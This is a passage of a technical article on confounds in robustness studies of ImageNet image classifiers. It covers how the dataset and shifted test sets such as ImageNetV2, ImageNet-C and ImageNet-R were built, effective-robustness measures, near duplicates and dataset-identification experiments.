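# Confounds that limit what robustness studies of ImageNet models can show, and how to remove them

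## What robustness studies of ImageNet models measure, and what a confound is

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, first described in 2009. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. In most research papers, though, the name refers to a smaller dataset with 1,000 classes, which the organisers of a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, took from the database and extended. Through the 2010s that dataset was the main benchmark for image classification, the task of naming the object in a picture. Models are scored on it by accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's top prediction matches the label.

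A model that scores well on ImageNet may still do badly on other pictures. Since 2019 researchers have built further test sets to measure this, and have run existing ImageNet models on them. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. A test set is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

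In these studies, accuracy repeatedly falls on the new test set, often steeply, and models that did better on ImageNet mostly still do better. How much either finding proves depends on how much the new test set differs from ImageNet, and most of these test sets still have a lot in common with it.

### Building the 1,000-class dataset

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers began by choosing the classes. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms with one meaning. Homonyms therefore belong to separate synsets. For example, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that "crane" has one synset for the bird and another for the machine, and that both are ImageNet classes. WordNet also arranges its synsets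 in a tree, from general to specific. The organisers picked 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, so a list that includes "whippet" cannot also include "dog".

The organisers chose the first classes at random in 2010 and removed obscure ones by hand. They changed 321 classes in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced 90 with breeds of dog to test finer distinctions. The list, which includes 120 dog breeds, has not changed since.

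The organisers then collected candidate images by querying several image search engines with the synonyms in each synset. A search engine typically returns a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they made more queries by adding a word from the parent synset ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and by translating into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidate images. They saw a batch of images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image. The number of votes needed depended on the class, since people agree more readily about "cat" than about "Burmese cat". To set that number, the organisers had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each synset and used the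 results to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. The labels are accurate by this standard. Precision was 99.7% in a check of 80 synsets, and a later check of 1,500 of the competition's test images found 5 errors. But the organisers only asked workers whether an image that a search engine had returned for a class contained that object, and never asked them to name what they saw.

The version of ImageNet in standard use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The training images come from the older database. The organisers gathered the validation and test images afterwards with the same strategy, up to three years later according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, and split them at random. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues,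 2019) notes that the training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so the two sets differ slightly in source. Because the organisers kept the test labels secret, most papers report accuracy on the validation images, and that is what "ImageNet accuracy" normally means.

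### Six shifted test sets

Six test sets come up again and again.

- ImageNetV2 is a repeat of the validation set: Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr and gathered 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-C is the validation set with damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities.
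- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50, a widely used network, got them wrong.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other "renditions" of ImageNet objects, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected to test recognition without natural textures.
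- ImageNet-Sketch has 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes; Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, found them through Google image searches for "sketch of" the class name.
- ObjectNet consists of 50,000 photographs of household objects. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers to take them at home, with instructions on the room, the camera angle and the rotation of the object.

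Researchers still use these sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as its natural distribution shifts, and the ordinary ImageNet validation set as the in-distribution reference.

All six keep something from ImageNet, which the table groups under five features: the images, their source, the list of classes, how people labeled the images, and the models researchers usually test.

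| Test set | Images | Source | Classes | Annotation | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New | Shared: Flickr | Shared: all 1,000 | Shared: same crowd-worker task | Shared |
| ImageNet-C | Shared, with corruptions | Shared | Shared: all 1,000 | Shared: the old labels carry over | Shared |
| ImageNet-A | New | Partly shared: Flickr, also iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo | Shared: 200 of them | Different: user tags, a model filter, graduate students | Shared; ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s also filtered the images |
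| ImageNet-R | New | Mostly shared: chiefly Flickr | Shared: 200 of them | Partly shared: crowd workers, then graduate students | Shared |
| ImageNet-Sketch | New | Partly shared: Google image search | Shared: all 1,000 | Different: cleaning by hand | Shared |
| ObjectNet | New | Different: workers' homes | Shared: the 113 that count for ImageNet models | Different: workers photograph an object they have been told to find | Shared |

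The last column is the same for all six because they are test sets with no training set of their own. A researcher who uses one needs a model that has already learned the classes from another dataset, nearly always ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues even forbid users to update any model on their images.

For ImageNet-A's dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 images. A filter using ResNet-50, a model trained on ImageNet, reduced these to 8,925. A cap on repeats of the same mistake left 1,452, and graduate students chose 80 of those. The ResNet-50 filter therefore removed far more images than the students did.

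### Accuracy drop, ranking and effective robustness

The simplest measure in these studies is the accuracy drop, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. It is 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and 40 to 45 on ObjectNet.

The difference between the two accuracies is meaningful only if both cover the same classes. ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its makers chose them partly so that confusing any two would be a gross mistake. ResNet-50's accuracy is 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of those 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a drop of 56 points, as Hendrycks and colleagues report. Using its 76.1% accuracy on all 1,000 classes instead would give a drop of only 40 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) likewise restricts the ImageNet test set to the classes of each shifted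 set before comparing the two.

A second measure is the model ranking, the order of models by accuracy on a given test set. Researchers rank the same models on the old and the new test set and check whether the order changes. The ranking can stay the same however much accuracy drops, as it does when every model loses 12 points. Small changes in rank often mean little. On ImageNetV2, PNASNet falls from first to third and NASNet-A rises from fourth to first, but both score 72.2%, with a margin of error of about one point either way.

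Neither figure isolates robustness. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's by only 5, so it would be odd to call B more robust. B's lead on the shifted set may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

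Their remedy is effective robustness, a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that one would predict from its ID accuracy:

effective robustness = acc_ood − β(acc_id)

The function β is the baseline. Taori and colleagues obtained it from 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness, by plotting the shifted accuracy of each against its ordinary accuracy and fitting a line. They fitted it on the logit scale, which stretches accuracies near 0 and 1. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline out as

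β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

where x is the ID accuracy as a fraction, expit is the inverse of logit and turns the result back into an accuracy, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. A model above it does better on the shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

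A simplified example uses percentages instead of logits. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues also fitted a straight line: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scores 78.3% on the original validation set, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new images. It actually scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, well inside the margin of error. ResNet-152 lost 11.3 points on the new images, about as much as expected for a model with its original accuracy.

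The logit scale is useful because a straight line fits poorly at low accuracies. One entry in the same study used Fisher vectors, a technique from before neural networks became standard in the field. It scored 35.1% on the old images and 24.1% on the new ones. The straight line predicts 18.8% on the new images, so the method would appear to have more than 5 points of effective robustness. A logit line through two other models in the study, AlexNet (56.5% and 44.0%) and ResNet-152, predicts about 25.8%, which removes the apparent advantage. An effective-robustness score therefore depends on the shape of the baseline, especially for models whose accuracy is far from that of the models used to fit it.

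Even with a good baseline, positive effective robustness does not guarantee a useful model. On a test set of video frames, Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to an image, computed to mislead a model) were 6.7 points above the line on average. Yet ResNet-50s with that training were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50s without it. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted low accuracy on the shifted frames. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes. Effective robustness also depends on a single ID test set, and Shi and colleagues note that this is fair only if every model in the comparison was trained on data that match it.

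Studies define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. By that definition, ResNet-152 scores 0.86 on ImageNetV2 and AlexNet scores 0.78, although both lie close to the common trend. This ratio still rises with ID accuracy, whose effect Taori and colleagues set out to remove. The 2026 study does also compare models at matched ID accuracy, but its effective robustness figures cannot be compared with those that use Taori and colleagues' definition.

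### Two questions, and what counts as a confound

Taori and colleagues call ordinary accuracy a "confounder". A confound is a feature that could itself produce the result, and that either varies along with the factor under study or is shared by the compared conditions. In the made-up case, ordinary accuracy varies along with the choice of model and could by itself explain B's lead. A shared feature can also explain a result. If a ranking comes out the same on two test sets, the top designs may be better in general, or the two test sets may be so alike that the same peculiarities raise a model's score on both.

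Barbu and colleagues use "confound" more narrowly, for cues inside the pictures, such as a kitchen background that helps a model identify a kettle. The confounds at issue in comparisons between datasets come from the design of the study.

Whether a shared feature is a confound depends on the question, and researchers put two different questions to the same test sets.

One question in robustness studies is whether a trained ImageNet model stays accurate on other data. Someone about to use a particular model in a product needs to know this. The object of study is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training on ImageNet produced.

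The other question is whether model designs would have ranked the same on other data. ResNet beat the older VGG design on ImageNet, and the field moved on to ResNets. Would ResNet still have won if everyone had been competing on some other large dataset? This question is about the design itself, before it is trained on any data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) distinguish the two questions, calling the first the robustness of ImageNet models and the second the external validity of model development on ImageNet. External validity is the extent to which a result from one dataset holds under quite different conditions.

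A result for one set of trained weights may not hold for the architecture in general. A trained DenseNet-121, another standard network, classifies about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Those weights do very badly on ImageNet-A, but we can't infer from this whether DenseNet would beat VGG if someone trained both from random starting weights on a different set of images.

The class list is the clearest example of a feature that is necessary for one question and a confound for the other. An ordinary ImageNet classifier can only answer with one of its 1,000 classes. It will therefore misclassify a pair of cleats, which are not on the list, however robust it is. A test of fixed weights has to use classes the model can output, which is why ObjectNet scores for ImageNet models cover only 113 of its 313 classes.

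A model design isn't tied to ImageNet's classes, because one can give it a new final layer for any list of classes and train it from scratch. Keeping ImageNet's list is therefore a choice, and it weakens the test. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so about one validation image in eight shows a dog whose breed the model has to identify. Suppose a design ranks high on ImageNet because it is good with fur. It would also rank high on ImageNetV2, which has the same classes, and the agreement would look like proof that the design is good in general. Only a dataset with other classes could reveal the mistake.

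Similarly, the trained weights are the subject of the first question but a confound for the second, because every design is tested on the new images after training on ImageNet. Shared images, sources and annotation are less necessary for either question. Even for a fixed model, steady accuracy on new Flickr photographs supports little beyond a claim about Flickr photographs.

Salaudeen and Hardt list five confounds in earlier work, all with the second question in mind:

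1. The evaluation images are ImageNet's own, with corruptions.
2. The images come from the same data source, Flickr.
3. The image classes are the same.
4. The labels come from the same procedure, human annotation.
5. The models under test are the same ones, already trained on ImageNet.

They claim that these features "may be responsible for the observed robustness of rankings", meaning that earlier studies cannot rule this out. This does not establish that any of the five produced the stable rankings, or how strongly. In response, they built ImageNot, a dataset that avoids all five.

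The list is more accurate than the citations attached to it. Salaudeen and Hardt place ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R under the first item, but both consist of newly gathered images. They name only ImageNetV2 under Flickr and under human annotation, although ImageNet-R's images also came mainly from Flickr, and crowd workers reviewed them using a modified version of ImageNetV2's interface. With those corrections, the six test sets differ considerably in how many confounds they have. ImageNet-C has all five, while ObjectNet has only the class list and the ImageNet-trained models.

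## Test sets made by altering ImageNet's own images

The easiest way to build a shifted test set is to damage ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Nobody has to collect or label new images, and because every damaged image has a clean original, any change in a model's answers must come from the damage. This pairing is useful for testing whether a trained model tolerates blur or noise, but it is a weakness when testing whether model designs would rank the same on other data, because the test set still contains the same pictures.

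### ImageNet-C and its error measures

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The effects range from barely noticeable to strong enough to hide the object.

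Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s,c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

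A second measure subtracts each model's error on clean images, so that only the extra errors count:

Relative CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) − 5·E_clean] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c) − 5·A_clean]

On this measure, again averaged over the corruptions, ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images was "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". But the relative measure has its own bias towards weak models, because a model that classifies few clean images correctly has little accuracy to lose.

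### Why the new score follows the old one

Accuracy on corrupted images has two parts:

corrupted accuracy = clean accuracy × share kept + (1 − clean accuracy) × share gained

The share kept is the fraction of a model's correct answers that stay correct after the images are corrupted. The share gained is the fraction of its wrong answers that become correct, and is normally small.

Suppose model A has 80% clean accuracy and keeps 60% of its correct answers on the altered images, while model B has 70% clean accuracy and keeps 65%. If neither model correctly classifies any image it had missed, A scores 48% and B scores 45.5%, so A ranks first although B is more robust. B would have to keep 68.6% of its correct answers to match A. If both models also correctly classify 5% of the images they had missed, the scores become 49% and 47%, and A still ranks first.

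In general, B overtakes A only if the ratio of B's share kept to A's is larger than the ratio of A's clean accuracy to B's. This is hard to meet when their clean accuracies are far apart. Hendrycks and Dietterich list seven networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50, with clean error rates from 43.5% down to 23.9%. Of the 21 possible pairs, 19 have the same order by mCE as by clean error. Reversals are easier when clean accuracies are close. For example, DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a better mCE (73.4 against 76.7).

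Reusing ImageNet's images does not fully explain why models that do well on the originals also do well on altered versions, since a better model would usually do better on new photographs too. But if a design does well partly because researchers spent years choosing designs by their scores on these 50,000 images, some of that advantage will survive a little blur, though it would disappear on new images. This effect is probably small for ImageNet models. On the line Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.11 extra points on the new ones. If much of the progress had been specific to the old images, the slope should have been below 1.

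### ImageNet-W: a change that does reorder models

A test set made from ImageNet's own images can still give an unstable ranking of models. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many training images in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. Networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% across all classes.

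To measure the shortcut, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models they tested, while accuracy on actual cartons rose by 26.7 points. The damage was very uneven:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-W |
|---|---|---|
| RG-32gf, a large convolutional network | 80.8% | 66.7% |
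| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.9% | 67.2% |

All three models had trained only on ImageNet. ViT-B/32 goes from last to first, passing a model that had been almost five points ahead. Reusing the same images therefore tends to keep the new ranking close to the old one, but a change that lowers some models' accuracy much more than others' can still reorder them. If models keep their ranking on ImageNet-C, that is some evidence that their designs cope about equally well with its 15 corruptions, but much weaker evidence about how they compare on different pictures.

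### Whether robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts

Researchers also use altered images as a substitute for real changes in data, because test sets that capture those changes are expensive to collect. Taori and colleagues checked how well this works by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, using edited images, and seven were natural shifts, using unedited ones. They then correlated the models' robustness to corruptions with their effective robustness, which already accounts for clean accuracy, on the natural test sets.

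| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption robustness (r) |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2. For the first set of video frames, it accounts for about 37%. Robustness to adversarial perturbations had lower correlations on all four sets, ranging from −0.26 to 0.36.

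The ImageNetV2 figure is weaker evidence against these test sets than it looks, because there was so little effective robustness to predict. Even the models that stood out on ImageNetV2, all trained on far more data than ImageNet, had only one or two points of it. Taori and colleagues also note that their result concerns an average over many corruptions and that single corruptions may be better predictors. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more closely with the natural shifts than most corruptions did. But training on those two corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness, so the correlation doesn't seem to be causal.

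Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an early version of this result. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. The methods included larger models, extra training data and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. On ImageNet-R, combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs barely changed. Taori and colleagues confirmed in the later version of their paper that this combination has 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

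Data augmentation did not reliably improve robustness to other natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs and tested them on French ones. The error of a plain ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the error on the French photographs to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint or zoom, the methods helped about as much as their higher accuracy on unshifted photographs would predict.

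The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Training on corrupted images seems to help with real changes in blur and texture, but does little for a change of country or camera angle. An ImageNet-C score can therefore serve as a proxy for robustness to real changes in blur and texture, but not to natural shift in general.

### Training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

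Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's own corruptions, since a model could then learn the test, but they allow other distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the allowed distortions can still resemble the test's corruptions. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an image that looks like motion blur. Models trained on such images do better on motion blur, even without training on motion blur itself.

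Two augmentation methods may differ both in how much general robustness they give and in how much they happen to resemble the test. This resemblance is a confound that varies along with the factor under study.

To measure how closely augmentations resemble corruptions, Mintun and colleagues described each one by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer. They then measured the distance from each corruption to only the closest of many sampled augmentations, because a network can learn from very few similar examples. They trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic transforms on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error was above 0.6.

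They also built a second test, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would do about as well on it as on ImageNet-C. The last two columns below give the improvement over that baseline model, in percentage points.

| Training augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
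|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of transforms) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures in artistic styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of simple transforms) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
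| DeepAugment (distortions made by a network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points, while the baseline improved by 0.4. Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix kept more than half of its gain over the baseline, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain and fell behind AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet. The last three rows come from downloaded models with different training settings, so their gains are less exact. Five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions are just harder.

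ImageNet-C-bar's ranking also depends on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. Even so, broad methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment do improve robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, by perhaps half as much as ImageNet-C suggests.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance may also explain the dispute over natural shifts, because training on synthetic distortions would help only with real ones that look similar. Their explanation fits the results for blurry photographs and French shops, but they did not test it on real images.

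### Near duplicates between the training and validation sets

Reuse also slightly affects ImageNet's ordinary test score, because some validation images are nearly identical to training images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for these images in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers. They counted two images as near duplicates if their lists were less than 0.05 apart. This threshold mostly catches copies with a small crop or shift, but it may also catch separate photographs that look almost identical.

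| Test set | Images searched | With a near duplicate in ImageNet's training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 2.67% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 0.35% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 0.13% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 0.04% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0% |

If a model would get 75% of the 1,336 images right without having seen the copies, seeing them could raise that to 100% at most. Its overall accuracy would then rise by 2.67% of 25 points, or about 0.7 points. Models lose 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, so near duplicates can explain only a small part of that drop. They affect rankings even less, because most of the gain is common to all the models and only differences in how well they memorise can change the order. The effect could still matter between models a few tenths of a point apart.

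ImageNet-C includes altered versions of the same 1,336 pictures. Recalling the copies could raise accuracy more on this test set because models make more errors on it. Mintun and colleagues measured a 58.1% error for ResNet-50, so perfect recall of the copies would add at most about 1.6 points to its accuracy.

### Which test sets reuse images, and how to avoid it

Salaudeen and Hardt cite three test sets as examples of the confound of reused images, but only ImageNet-C is a correct example. The other two, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, consist almost entirely of new images, according to the duplicate counts. ImageNet-R's pictures, some of them drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, are of a kind that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out ("photos only, no painting, no drawings"). ImageNet-W, which Salaudeen and Hardt describe elsewhere in their paper, would have been a correct second example.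 When older studies find that a ranking holds on ImageNet-R, shared pictures therefore cannot explain it, although shared classes and shared training still might.

There are three remedies, and each leaves something in place.

**New images** break the link to particular pictures and remove nearly all near duplicates, as the figures for ImageNetV2 show, but the other four confounds remain in that test set. Testers also lose the pairing of clean and damaged versions unless they corrupt the new images and compare the clean and corrupted versions.

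A duplicate search takes little work. One can drop the 1,336 images and score models on the other 48,664. This removes at most about a point of inflation and leaves the rest of the overlap in place. The result also depends on the similarity threshold.

**Corruptions unlike the training augmentations** show whether a method's robustness extends beyond the corruptions in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, just as researchers hold back test images. The four spare corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. New corruptions are usually still applied to the same pictures. ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC both use ImageNet's images, though *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes ImageNet-3DCC as using 3D geometry to make the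 corruptions more realistic. *MiMu* (2025) lays watermarks over pictures from an ImageNet-based set. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that a set of edits covers only some of them. For example, a model that passes ImageNet-W can ignore a watermark but may still depend on the background.

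## Test images drawn from the same websites

Testing on new photographs avoids overlap in individual pictures. But if the new photographs come from the same websites as the old ones, the same sort of people took them for much the same reasons, and the same search tools found them.

### What a shared source keeps the same

Nearly all of ImageNet's validation images come from Flickr, where people post photographs because they want others to see them. Barbu and colleagues argue that this motive biases such collections against many backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions, and against partly hidden objects. For example, few people post a picture of a chair lying on its side in a dark hallway. Searching for images of a class adds another bias, because the results are mostly pictures whose titles or tags match the query.

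The date of the images also matters, because, as Recht and colleagues point out, cars and mobile phones have changed a lot since ImageNet was assembled in the late 2000s. For ImageNetV2 they therefore took only Flickr images from a similar upload period and matched the mix of search queries within each class. These choices were right for testing whether accuracy holds up on new images from the same source, but a test of whether model designs would rank the same elsewhere should vary the factors they hold constant. Accuracy still fell on ImageNetV2, so a shared source does not guarantee stable accuracy.

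ImageNet's training images came from a wider mix of sources than its validation images, so testing a model on the validation set already involves a small change of source. ImageNetV2 was built to match only the validation set, so the change is about the same for both test sets. Comparing a model's scores on the two therefore can't show how much that change lowers accuracy.

### How easily a classifier can name the dataset

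Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested how distinctive image collections are with a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier had to name which of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, a picture came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, according to *Name that manufacturer* (2020), which applies the same idea to head scans. Part of the explanation is that the datasets had different purposes, as one was a collection of cars and another of scenes. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) attributes most of the bias to such differences in purpose, but adds that some of it remains even when one isolates particular objects.

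Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with six large, general collections:

- YFCC, 100 million Flickr images
- CC, 12 million captioned images from around the internet
- DataComp and LAION, both from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages
- WIT, from Wikipedia
- ImageNet

Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each dataset to identify which dataset an image came from. On unseen images, it was right 84.7% of the time for YFCC, CC and DataComp, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and 69.2% of the time for all six datasets. Twenty researchers who tried the three-way version averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and treated them as separate datasets. Accuracy on unseen images was then no better than chance, so the network's success depends on real differences between the datasets.

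The results for all 20 possible sets of three datasets suggest how much the source contributes. Classifiers scored above 80% on sixteen of the sets. The other four, on which they scored 62.8% to 72.1%, are the only sets that contain both DataComp and LAION. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart. Both come from Common Crawl, but their makers also used CLIP to filter them, so the shared source may not be the only reason.

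Two collections can differ recognizably even when they draw images from the same website. The highest score, 92.7%, was for telling apart YFCC, CC and ImageNet. Even if every error had involved an image from YFCC or ImageNet, the network would have classified 89% of the images from those two correctly, although Flickr supplied all of YFCC and part of ImageNet. ImageNet's makers searched for particular objects and had workers check the results, and this selection apparently makes its images distinguishable from others.

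### What the classifiers pick up

Two later studies disagree about how the networks tell which dataset an image came from. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, replaced the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp with versions that keep only one kind of information, and trained a new network on each version.

| What the network received | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) |
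|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of object types | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes marked with object names | 61.9% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that the datasets differ in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. YFCC's pictures are also darker.

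Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that the networks used a more trivial cue, the faint traces left when images are shrunk to the same size. These traces depend on an image's original size, which differs across the three datasets. To test this, they fed meaningless computer-generated textures to networks already trained to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures that started at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, which is typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Shrinking every photograph to 112 × 112 and enlarging it again, which blurs these traces, cut accuracy from around 85% to around 70%, though it also destroys some real detail.

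Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same image, and had an algorithm sort the descriptions into three clusters. The clusters matched the three datasets only 47% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the differences in content are small.

That conclusion is too strong, because the algorithm never saw which dataset an image came from. It could group images by whatever varied most, such as whether they showed people or products, even if all three datasets contain both. A simple classifier trained with the dataset labels reached 66.9% accuracy on the same DINOv2 descriptions. This is close to the 63.8% that Zeng and colleagues obtained from captions, which can hardly contain traces of resizing. Content alone seems to identify the dataset for roughly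 two in three images, and technical traces seem to account for much of the rest.

Neither figure measures how much a change of source hurts a model. A resizing trace could reveal where a picture came from without making the objects in it harder to recognise. For a more direct test, Liu and He trained one network on each of the six datasets, without class labels, to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then measured each network's loss, a score for its errors, on all six datasets. On every dataset, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On ImageNet's images, the loss was 1.74 for the ImageNet network, 1.97 for the CC network and 2.03 for the YFCC network. Training only on Flickr images (YFCC) therefore prepared a network no better for ImageNet than training on a broader sample of the web (CC). The DataComp and LAION networks, however, had almost the same loss as each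 other on both of those datasets.

### ObjectNet and photographs taken to order

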